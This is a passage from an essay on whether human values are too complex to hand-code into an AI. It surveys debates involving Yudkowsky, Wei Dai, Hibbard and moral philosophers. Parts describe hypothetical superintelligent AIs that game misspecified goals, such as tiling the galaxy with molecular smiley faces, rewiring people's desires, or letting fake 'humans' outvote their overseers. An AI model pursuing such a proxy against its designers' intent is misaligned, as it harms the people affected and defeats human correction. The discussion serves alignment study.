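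The coin flips can be copied straight from the file, but a brain has no labelled file of values, and behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a man resolves every morning to give up gambling and gambles every night. He may value gambling and deceive himself about it, or he may value giving it up and lack self-control. Both accounts fit everything he does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simpler account does not settle the question. The simpler account may well be that he wants exactly what he does, since it needs no separate theory of his mistakes.

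The instruction to the AI therefore has to include a way to tell people's values from their mistakes. According to the summary of a page on this problem linked from Yudkowsky's 2016 entry, no one yet knows a simple rule for turning observations of humans into their true values. Such a rule might fit in a paragraph, or it might be nearly as long as a description of the values themselves if what counts as a mistake depends on what the person values.

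### Vagueness, and complexity for its own sake

Complex values need not be vague. A telephone directory, for example, is long but precise. The word "heap" is vague, since nobody can say how many grains make one, but it can be explained briefly. Vagueness could shorten a description of human values, because where people have no settled view, whoever writes the description can choose the answer that takes fewer bits.

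The claim also doesn't imply that people value complexity. One LessWrong contributor did suggest that moral intuitions follow some rough notion of complexity, which would explain why happiness from rich experience seems good and happiness from a wire and a battery seems repellent. The contributor admitted that Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong notion, since it is high for random noise. A reader had suggested that maximising it might produce pure disorder, and the contributor agreed that heating a person to the highest attainable temperature would maximise it.

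Szabo's *Measuring Complexity* (1994) had dealt with much the same problem by comparing a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor, both of which take many bits to describe. Szabo thought logical depth, the amount of computation needed to produce a pattern, came closer to measuring value. But another reader's objection to the LessWrong proposal also applies to logical depth. People want one another to be happy for specific reasons, which merely happen not to be simple. They want someone to be happy because she enjoys a work of art, not because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars she passed on the way to work was prime.

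### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued on LessWrong in 2010 that complex values need not produce a complex future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this orders of magnitude more than about anything else. As long as it can't act on the wish, it behaves much like a person. But if it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI fills the universe with orgasmium. The result is a rather simple universe, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

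Dai thought people might be in a similar position. Most of their wants are easy to satisfy, and there may be only a few that could still use more resources after receiving a galaxy's worth. Suppose nine values are worth at most 100 each, however many resources they receive, while a tenth value is worth 1 for every star devoted to it, and there are 100 billion stars. If the values simply add up, an AI that pursues only the tenth value loses at most 900 out of about 100 billion, or less than one part in 100 million. Builders might then specify only the few values that keep benefiting from more resources and avoid the difficulties of extracting the rest from people.

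Dai noted that this depends on adding the values together. If they multiply, a zero for any of the nine makes the total zero. Even if they add, the lost 900 might include every friendship and every person now alive, and anyone who finds that loss unacceptable does not weigh her values this way. Dai was not sure that only a few human values keep growing. He had hesitated to publish the idea because he thought underestimating the complexity of value was arguably a greater danger than overlooking this possibility.

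One commenter thought that LessWrong readers more often made the opposite mistake and inferred complex values from complex outcomes. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but the programs that pursue it are intricate, and an AI that wanted only orgasmium would still have to master interstellar travel and nuclear fusion. Another commenter replied that such things look complex without needing a long description. If the set of possible outcomes is finite, a short program can check every one and print whichever the utility function U ranks highest, so:

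K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of possible outcomes) + K(U) + a constant

This holds for every best outcome only if there are no ties. If there are ties, it guarantees only that one of the best outcomes is simple. A commenter illustrated this with the equation sin(*x*) = 0. Zero is a solution, but so is pi multiplied by any whole number, including a random one a million digits long. A simple goal can therefore lead to a complex future, as Dai had said. The inequality also sets no minimum for the complexity of the best outcome, so a long U can have a very simple best outcome, as the alien's does.

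### Whether reflection would leave simple values

A year later, in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?* (2011), Dai questioned whether human values are complex. The usual argument for complexity is that evolution gave people many separate drives, but that argument concerns the motives people have now, and Dai asked which of them people would keep. He took up an idea from Scott Alexander, who then blogged as Yvain, that our actual values are those we would endorse in reflective equilibrium. A person reaches this state by revising her principles and particular judgements until they no longer conflict. Dai suggested that most apparent values could easily be mere behaviour, which people would discard after enough thought.

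The commenter cousin_it asked whether Dai would discard boredom, or sympathy for other conscious people. Dai thought it plausible. He sometimes wished he were less easily bored, and he suspected that he disliked the idea of a future without boredom mostly because he wanted to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. He also thought that people have to create a utility function from their intuitions, so they need a reason to put in each value, including pleasure.

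cousin_it then pointed out that the result of reflection depends on where it starts. cousin_it would begin by strengthening the safeguards against simplification, Dai would begin by weakening his, and they could end up with very different values. cousin_it concluded that reflective equilibrium was of almost no use for building a Friendly AI. Dai accepted that people could diverge, and this fitted his argument. Someone who already feels strongly that morality should be simple might well end up with simple values, and an argument from evolution could not show that this person was wrong about them.

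cousin_it also tried a humbler goal. An AI asked for a cheeseburger must not burn the world or kill the neighbour's dog for meat, which seems to require a lot of information about people. Dai suggested a utility function that penalises anything consequential, other than a cheeseburger, for crossing some geographical boundary. This is short in English, but only because the reader already has an idea of what is consequential.

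Another commenter thought that the claim that values are simple should need strong evidence. Very few possible sets of values are simple, and brains are full of accidental detail, so expecting values to reduce to a neat rule is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid. Yudkowsky argued similarly in his 2016 Arbital entry, writing that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This greatly understated his case, because ten bytes are 80 bits and, by the same counting as for the coin flips, the fraction is less than one in 10²³.

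But that calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and the digits of pi show that a string can look random when it isn't. A reader of Dai's post similarly objected that much of mathematics is simple, so the claim that minds are not simple needs an argument. Dai added that some of the brain's detail, such as the random swearing of a person with Tourette syndrome, clearly has nothing to do with value.

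The most damaging reply was about utilitarianism, which Dai saw as a plausible end point for people who want simple values. One commenter listed questions that a programmer would still have to answer to specify its seemingly short goal, the greatest overall welfare. Do two exact copies of a happy mind count twice? Does a machine become ten times more valuable by storing a bigger number in a register? The programmer would also have to choose between total and average welfare and find a way to compare infinite worlds. A different answer to any of these questions can dramatically change which futures are best, and the commenter said that in 60 years utilitarians had made little progress towards a theory precise enough to program.

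Dai answered that utilitarians had little reason to attempt such a theory until recently. He also said that the list shows that all values are complex, but not that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. But he conceded that this might be enough to make hand-coding unlikely to succeed, which is most of what Yudkowsky needed for his warning to AI builders.

The same commenter expected much of the complexity to survive reflection, because many values are self-preserving. People who want varied experiences, or want to protect those they love, also want to keep wanting these things. Another commenter replied that many beliefs are self-preserving too, which is little reason to keep them. A later reader doubted that reflection discards values at all and thought that it mostly ranks them. This reader did not disapprove of browsing funny websites but approved more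 of writing a novel, and expected to have no reservations about browsing after doing a good bit of work on the novel.

Dai concluded that if the right values may be simple, someone might find them within a few decades and write them directly into an AI, so coherent extrapolated volition would no longer be the obvious best approach. One commenter objected that builders who don't know the right values could pass on to the AI only their confused and complicated state of knowledge about them.

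## Why human values were thought to be many and irreducible

The evolutionary argument that Dai doubted comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, published on 13 November 2007. Yudkowsky borrowed the word "godshatter" from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a dying superintelligence packs fragments of itself into a human mind. In the essay, the fragments are human desires, and the mindless process of natural selection replaces the superintelligence as their source.

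### Many drives from one criterion

Natural selection has a single criterion, which is whether a gene leaves more copies of itself than its rivals do. The corresponding measure for an animal is its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that reach later generations, including those it helps its relatives pass on. A person's sister counts for half because she has a 50% chance of sharing any given variation in that person's genes.

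An animal that wanted only to pass on its genes is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would stop eating sweets once they reduced its chances of reproducing. Yudkowsky sometimes met people who thought such an animal would starve without a separate desire for food. He answered that it would only need to know that it would starve if it didn't eat. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she became so ill that she took more from the family than she gave, and would then kill herself.

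People are not like this because, Yudkowsky argues, selection had no way to make them so. The concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and an earlier brain could not have worked out that eating sugary fruit in autumn would help it store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Selection instead favoured brains that found fruit pleasant, and each animal learned for itself how to get more. Animals likewise came to enjoy sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out, because these had tended to go with reproduction.

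When human ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed. Selection cannot redesign a whole system at once, and applying a new ability to old rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them, as an engineer might have, with one goal and a list of facts about how to achieve it. The rewards therefore work without any reference to fitness, which is why people use contraception and listen to Bach. Yudkowsky makes the same point about food in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, remarking that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

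The evidence for how each drive arose is weaker than the evidence that people do not aim at fitness. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later proposal to base an AI's goals on that science, concedes that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. The number of drives is also uncertain, since Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech. One argument on LessWrong is that, because the human genome is small, our values have tens or hundreds of inborn sources, each about as complicated as a rough face detector. That estimate is compatible with complex values if what a person wants also depends on everything she has learned. But the estimate makes it seem about right to conclude, as the summary accompanying LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the essay did, that given how values arose, there is no reason to expect them to be simple.

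A larger gap remains in the argument, because many drives might still serve one terminal value. Yudkowsky himself held that selection worked through rewards. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure or happiness is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, can accept this account and still say that people want only a good feeling, which they get from apples, sex and Bach.

### Pleasure without the achievement

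Yudkowsky answered the hedonist nine days later in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where he described a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had told him that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he thought such pills were possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said that was why he would make sure never to take one.

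The pill gives all the joy of research and more, so someone who did research only for the joy would have no reason to refuse it. Yudkowsky also said he would not move into a perfect simulation, even if he could take another pill to forget that he had done so. He can't be refusing in order to avoid the unpleasant thought of living a lie, because he would never have that thought.

The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they chose while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it was all real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, and partly because we want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind.

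Most of what people do makes them happier, but this doesn't show that they do it only for that reason. A person can want something both for itself and for what it leads to. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, gives the example of someone who wants a dog and also wants the company it would provide. All values reduce to happiness only if nobody ever wants anything else for its own sake. Yudkowsky, who credits the point to Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, notes that even showing happiness to be the most important consideration in every decision would not be enough to prove this.

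In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that we care only about our own states of mind. When told about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached a feeling of importance to that decision. Yudkowsky thinks this reply confuses utility, which belongs to outcomes, with expected utility, which belongs to actions. The philosopher has switched from a claim about which futures the mother wants to a claim about how highly she rated pushing her son. Even a paperclip maximizer takes the action it rates highest, so we can't learn what she wants from the rating. We could find out by offering her a choice between a future in which her son lives but she believes him dead, and one in which he dies but she believes him alive. If she cared only about her state of mind, she would choose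 the second.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that he had stopped asking why he valued things. If he values something that others don't, the reader argued, it must make him happy to value it, so "happiness" is our conventional name for the last reason in any chain, like the QED at the end of a proof. Hedonism is then true by definition, but it no longer helps anyone decide whether to take the pill, because a person would count as pursuing happiness whether they accepted or refused it.

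Hedonists can do better by doubting the intuition. A LessWrong commenter claimed to value only happiness, though not their own in particular. Another reader asked whether it would be good if the commenter developed dementia in five years and became slightly happier as a result, with nobody else less happy. The commenter replied that the idea was upsetting and that they might well choose differently because of it. A hedonist should expect that from someone the idea upsets. When the conversation turned to freedom, the commenter asked whether the question was about what made them happy or about what mattered morally.

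Several things besides a love of truth could make people refuse the machine. They may dislike the electrodes, or not believe that it would work. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that even the pill could work, since the mind would look for its accomplishment and find none. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, points out that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one if the two reliably go together. Knowing the truth nearly always helps us get what we want, so we might still insist on it in an imaginary case where it doesn't help.

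Experiments suggest that people refuse the machine partly for reasons other than a love of reality. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case, asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all their lives and could now leave. Of those told only that their real lives were quite different, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison and about half of those told they would wake up as rich artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to whatever life they already have. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of his participants refused the machine in a version close to Nozick's, but only about half refused on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half his life in it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people would more readily take a pill than plug into a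 machine, which is a difficulty for an argument that begins with Stock's pill.

The refusals in Nozick's version therefore exaggerate how much people care about reality, but some of the concern seems genuine. If attachment to the familiar fully explained the refusals, about 84% of De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine when he told them little about the outside, but more than half chose to leave. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions. Most people would choose the machine over prison, but this is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because someone can want real experiences for their own sake and still give them up to escape misery.

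### What Frankena's list can prove

William Frankena listed human values in a long English sentence that Yudkowsky thought could not be expressed in a page of Python. The list begins with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength, followed by pleasure, happiness and contentment. Frankena then included truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, along with beauty, harmony and aesthetic experience. He also included virtue, love, friendship, cooperation and a just distribution of good and bad things, as well as power, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation.

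A hedonist could accept every item and say that people want them all for the sake of happiness. In his 2016 LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky tests this kind of claim by looking for a better means to the supposed end. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so an AI with little influence that pursued only happiness might well promote freedom. A much more powerful one would look for whatever produced the most happiness, which Yudkowsky expects to be a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks this outcome is missing something does not want freedom only as a means to happiness.

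Some items on the list might fail the test. For example, if nothing could threaten anyone, it's unclear what more a person would want from security. The test also depends on how people react to strange imaginary cases, so the doubts about the experience machine apply here too.

Even a long list of separate values need not be complex in the sense of needing a long program. A collector who wanted one gram of each of thirty chemical elements would have thirty goals, none reducible to another, and a programmer could write them all on a page. Yudkowsky also relies on the point that many of Frankena's words have no short definition that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones. For instance, a program would need to distinguish friendship from flattery. He offers the list only as a prompt to intuition and accepts that nobody can establish the claim definitely without first settling what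 makes a value correct.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core. Our ancestors had to find fruit trees, recognise poisonous snakes and work out who was plotting against them. These look like separate skills, but two principles, preferring simpler hypotheses and preferring those that fit the evidence, cover a great deal of all three. That is why people whose ancestors had faced only such problems could later discover general relativity. Yudkowsky thinks values have no such core. But the example shows that a varied list can have a core that isn't obvious, so the variety of Frankena's list doesn't rule one out.

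### The 8,000 parts of Deep Blue

Tim Tyler, a commenter on "Value is Fragile", thought that human values do have a simple target behind them. He compared them to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, one of which Michael Nielsen describes in detail. A rook is worth more on a column that no pawn is blocking. If the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue treated it as semi-transparent and gave the rook about half the value of an open column. According to Nielsen, this was critical in the second game of the match.

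Tyler argued that someone could throw all this information away and rebuild Deep Blue from the aim of winning at chess. The new machine would have different features and play just as well. Programmers who insisted on keeping the original 8,000 features would hold back every later version. He thought human values were also implementation details and "not the real target". In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero showed that he was right about chess. Given only the rules, it learned from games against itself to beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

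A later reader replied by imagining a Deep Blue with emotions, which took joy and satisfaction in each of its 8,000 features whether or not they helped it win. Losing them would be a disaster for this machine, and it would have no reason to care that its programmers wanted it to win. The reader thought humans are in the same position.

The real Deep Blue's features were instrumental, worth having only if they helped to win games. But people want friendship and music for their own sake, although the capacity for them may once have helped our ancestors to reproduce. A species rebuilt with reproduction as its aim would be very good at it and might have no music. In "Thou Art Godshatter", Yudkowsky mentions a fictional species changing in this direction, the aliens of Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye*, who slowly become obsessed with outbreeding one another.

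Tyler would probably not have minded the loss. He wrote that he cared more about whether our descendants "make it", for instance by outlasting the Sun, and that it seemed irrelevant whether they had a sense of humour. To that extent he and his critics disagreed about what to want, and a comparison with chess can't settle that. His comparison does fit some human drives, because people may themselves regard those drives as disposable. In the same discussion, Wei Dai called his taste for salt and sugar an accident of history and said he would not hesitate much to replace it.

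### Whether there is a definite set of values

Phil Goetz, another LessWrong contributor, doubted that anyone could sort human drives into those worth keeping and those that are mistakes. In *Human errors, human values* (2011), he accepted that a habit of judgement counts as a bias if it errs in the same direction across many subjects. Psychologists have mostly studied habits of that kind, but someone searching all of human behaviour for values would often be unable to tell whether a habit was a bias or a preference. His example is the finding that people who become paralysed are extremely depressed only for a time, and that lottery winners are very happy only for a time. Goetz thought this was a rule of thumb that helps people achieve what they prefer, though it could easily be called a failure to respond properly to one's circumstances. If he was right, an AI that corrected it would remove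 something useful.

Goetz went further in an exchange of comments, arguing that a system's terminal values are whatever its feedback corrects it towards. For humans that is reproductive success, so on his view everything people consciously value is instrumental. These conscious values are also often contradictory, and they differ between societies and over time. Looking for constant values would produce statements such as "Humans value sweet and salty tastes", which he did not think were the most important thing to pass on to the universe a billion years from now.

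His opponent answered that only minds have terminal values and evolution has no mind. The opponent argued that if the process that produced us decided our terminal values, there would be no reason to stop at reproduction, since evolution itself happens only because of the physical tendency towards disorder. The opponent proposed instead that a value is terminal when a person no longer cares how it came about, as with love. A third commenter imagined that the opponent had a twin raised in a Comanche tribe and thought, without evidence, that the two would list significantly different human values. The opponent, also without evidence, expected the twins to prefer different ways of life but to find, after explaining themselves to each other, that their values were very close.

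Goetz's opponent has the stronger argument about the word "terminal", since something wanted for its own sake remains so whatever caused the wanting. But it is still difficult to tell a preference from a bias. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, thinks intrinsic values are psychological facts that someone could in theory discover by analysing a person's brain. If he is right, Goetz has found a problem of measurement. But the analyst would still need a standard for what counts as an error, as with the man who gambles every night, and we have no agreed standard for Goetz's examples. There may therefore be no single set of human values whose length anyone could measure. Even then, an AI builder would have no less work, because the AI would still have to treat each doubtful habit as either a preference or a bias.

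### Monism and pluralism in philosophy

In ethics, monism is the view that only one thing is good for its own sake, and pluralism is the view that several things are. Jeremy Bentham was a monist who held that this one thing was pleasure. A reader told Yudkowsky in 2007 that philosophers generally argue against reducing all desires to happiness. Yudkowsky replied that he often saw people argue as if all desires did reduce to happiness, and gave the science writer Michael Shermer as an example.

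G. E. Moore attacked hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903) by imagining two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Yudkowsky considered much the same question in his essay on happiness, using a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room, and came to the opposite conclusion. He could not think of anything he valued that did not involve people and their experiences somewhere.

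They agree, though, that a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately, which Moore called the principle of organic unities. For Yudkowsky, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. Adding separate scores for truth and enjoyment would not capture this, so a description of human values must also cover how they combine. Ten values have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. Most probably don't matter, but whoever writes the description has to know which ones do.

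W. D. Ross defended a much shorter list than Frankena's. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he recognised four intrinsic goods: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. He thought that if two worlds contained equal amounts of pleasure, one with virtuous people would be better than one with vicious people. Ross also listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and denied that any general rule ranks them when they conflict, so people have to judge each case. A programmer who wanted to capture Ross's ethics would have to supply that judgement as well as the list.

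A LessWrong post of May 2012, "Alan Carter on the Complexity of Value", welcomed the work of Carter, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow who had independently developed a similar view. Carter argues that several different things contribute to the overall value of a situation, and that adding more of any one of them contributes less the more of it there already is. Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of effort between happiness and freedom, and that the overall value is, for illustration, the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Putting everything into happiness gives √100 = 10, while an even division gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If the agent added the amounts themselves, every division would give 100, and the agent would drop freedom altogether as soon as happiness took slightly less effort to produce.

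Carter's pluralism would be quite simple if happiness and freedom had short definitions, since the rule for combining them takes one line. The philosophers' arguments for pluralism therefore support Yudkowsky's claim that values do not reduce to one another, but give much less support to his claim that they need a long description. A monist could accept that second claim. A hedonist who cares only about worthwhile happiness, and does not count happiness from a wire in the brain or from imaginary friends, has a single value that might take as long to describe as everything on Frankena's list.

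## Proposals to give a superintelligent AI one simple goal

Yudkowsky wrote *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) about people he kept meeting who thought it would be easy to turn a moral belief into a goal for an AI. Each believed that all other values were mere consequences of a single principle, which Yudkowsky called the "One Great Moral Principle", and that a superintelligence needed nothing else. A philosopher can believe that only happiness is good for its own sake without ever defining "happiness", but someone who wants to build an AI on that belief has to turn it into a goal that a computer can pursue.

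He partly blamed himself. In his early writing he had called the criterion by which an AI steers its "supergoal", meaning a parent goal from which other goals derive. Some readers took the term to mean the greatest goal of all and set out to find it.

### Choosing the conclusions first

Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants the AI to maximise complexity. When he asks about a mother's love for her children, this person replies that the AI will see how complicated the relationship is and will therefore encourage it. But an AI searching for complexity would keep looking for something more complex than the first complicated thing that people happen to like, and by Kolmogorov's measure random noise is more complex than any family relationship. The person chose maternal love because they already thought it was good, and then looked for a way to derive it from the principle.

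Advocates of complexity as the single goal also justify it backwards, by appealing to other values. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters only because it makes the world more complex, and that we should stop valuing love if it became simpler. Advocates rarely say this, since it makes complexity less attractive. They say that complexity will lead to love, which appeals only to people who already value love. Yudkowsky saw the same problem with any moralist who recommends one great idea by listing its good consequences.

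This is a little too severe. Agreement with familiar judgements is some evidence for a moral principle, much as agreement with known observations is some evidence for a theory in physics. But it counts only if the principle leads to those judgements, and maximum complexity doesn't lead to maternal love.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defended happiness in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, arguing along the lines Yudkowsky had asked for. He thought happiness had the best claim to be the one thing without which nothing else is any good. He distinguished what a person aims at from what makes her life go better. Someone with a brain malfunction might sincerely aim to lose her friends, her knowledge and her happiness, but her life would go worse if she succeeded. Ord therefore held that Yudkowsky's case that people want more than happiness didn't show that anything else is good for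 them. Yudkowsky asked why he should listen to someone who told him that only happiness was good for him "whether you believe it or not", and why he shouldn't just answer no. Ord replied that neither side was ahead, since both had so far offered only their intuitions.

Ord was right about the score, and the charge of choosing conclusions first doesn't apply to him. But he wouldn't have built the AI either, because he had some doubts about happiness and a mistake would be so serious that he had "strong reservations" about making it a machine's goal. Muehlhauser and Helm later asked what would happen if a superintelligence adopted various academic moral theories, including the kind Ord held.

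### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had published a proposal of this kind in 2001. He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions, so that their "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans", rather than restrain them with laws, which he thought would always be ambiguous. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their values. Such a machine would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy, and it would learn to predict which actions would make people happy.

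Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. He asked whether, if an AI with such values became powerful enough, the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". A machine that had learned to recognise smiles from photographs might count both a real smile and a picture of one as smiles, and a picture a few molecules across is far easier to make than a happy person.

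Hibbard objected on a public mailing list in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) quoted his three complaints and answered them one at a time. The first complaint concerned the chapter's story about the US Army's failed attempt to train a neural network to find tanks. Hibbard said he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. Yudkowsky answered that the story illustrated a general problem with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. He added that Hibbard could always say some other algorithm would avoid the problem, but had not produced one.

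Hibbard's second objection was that the smiley-face example assumed an absurdly poor implementation. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was calling an AI stupid for departing from what its programmers wanted. He argued that the machine contains no separate intelligence that checks its goal and rejects it if it looks wrong. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, and a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the Army's photographs, would have learned the same thing as a small one. He also argued that correction would fail because of its timing. A young AI can't cover the galaxy in smiley faces, so nobody would correct it for doing so, and once it could, trillions of smiles would outweigh the frowns of a few programmers.

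Hibbard's third complaint was that Yudkowsky had criticised an old idea. In 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by human happiness as the first set recognised it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this design and the 2001 version. He kept the old passage because it explained Hibbard's approach more clearly to outsiders, but offered a footnote about the new design and a link to Hibbard's reply. He admitted he wouldn't enjoy seeing his own *Creating Friendly AI* quoted as an example of what not to do, but said it would be a legitimate example.

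Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, gave a longer answer on 15 June. He wrote that reinforcement learning means any method by which a system learns from rewards, not a particular algorithm, and he thought that human brains worked this way. He argued that Yudkowsky therefore had to show either that such systems can't become intelligent or that intelligent ones must become unfriendly. In Hibbard's view, Yudkowsky's scenario showed neither, because it described a machine intelligent enough to rule the world yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could of course tell them apart. He said the issue was whether it would put them in different categories, which the pictures alone could not determine.

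Hibbard accepted the distinction but said the argument still failed. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that they rely on such agreement whenever they talk. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn the human ones, except in borderline cases where people themselves disagree.

This is his best argument, and whether it works depends on how the machine recognises agreement. In the 2004 design, agreement comes from whatever the machine currently recognises as human. As long as it recognises eight billion people and little else, those people can correct its mistakes. But if it came to count some simple talking device as human and built a hundred billion of them, the devices would outvote the people, and each vote would reinforce the error. Yudkowsky had predicted something like this, with "tiny molecular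 speakers" saying that the machine had done a good job. Neither man showed how likely the machine would be to mistake such a device for a human in the first place.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of his idea, in which the machine would average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by increasing their number. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrated on those who needed help. It would also count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. They resemble the patches on the Outcome Pump, since each blocks a bad outcome that Hibbard had already thought of.

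By then Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wired recogniser, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably have failed. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake, which was that the machine would change people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He now considered the smiley-face argument moot but still thought it wrong.

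The machine in Hibbard's admission correctly recognises people and their satisfaction. If somebody wants a hundred things and has sixty of them, the machine could satisfy her completely by removing her desire for the other forty, which may be much easier than providing them. Hibbard's admission therefore supports Yudkowsky's wider doubt about simple goals, but not Yudkowsky's prediction of misclassified smiles.

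The dispute ended better than its tone suggested. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a new design to replace the old one, and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave it the institute's prize for the best paper on general AI safety at that year's conference. Hibbard became a research associate at the institute that December, according to his list of his work, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. He later argued that no set of rules could adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically, which is close to the complexity claim.

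### What examples leave open

Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in *Magical Categories* (2008) to explain the general problem. When people train a machine with labelled examples, many different concepts usually fit all the labels, and those concepts may classify the next case differently.

Even a tiny image allows many possible concepts. A grid of two by two pixels, each black or white, can show 16 images. A concept divides these into those it includes and those it excludes, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After ten labels, 64 are left, of which 32 include any given image the machine has not seen and 32 exclude it. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which has 2^65,536 possible versions and so allows 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

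A machine can therefore learn from a practical number of examples only if it already favours some concepts over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested that simplicity was the obvious bias to use. Another answered that it wasn't clear whether telling tanks from empty forest was simpler than telling cloudy days from sunny ones, and that an anti-tank unit and a company installing solar panels would want different answers from the same photographs. The counting argument shows that every learner needs a bias, but not how often an ordinary bias will differ from ours.

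Yudkowsky expected differences between the intended concept and the learned one to matter most in cases that only a powerful system could create. Suppose programmers train a machine on three pictures of smiles, labeled positive, and some pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. One concept that fits these labels includes only human smiles, and another also includes molecular smiley faces. No molecular smiley faces exist yet, so both concepts give the same answers, and the programmers can't tell which one the machine has learned until it is able to make those faces.

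New technology does this to human concepts as well. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to end her life support. Yudkowsky remarks that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not have taught an AI how to decide her case. Nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing for years with such severe brain damage, so the considerations that divided people over Schiavo would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures. People have to use other values to decide whether she counts as dead, and they might discover which of those values matter only by arguing about her case.

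Yudkowsky thought Hibbard had made two mistakes that are easy to make together. Hibbard had underestimated how complex a concept like "smile" is, because people apply their values to borderline cases without noticing. He had also imagined the machine looking for solutions that he would have liked himself, as the group selectionists had done with animals. Yudkowsky used the term "magical categories" for "simple little words" that supposedly carry everything the designer wants the AI to do.

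### The tank story

In the essay's version of the tank story, Army researchers photograph 100 camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 scenes of trees without tanks. They train a neural network on half of the photographs, and it labels the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tests it on other photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

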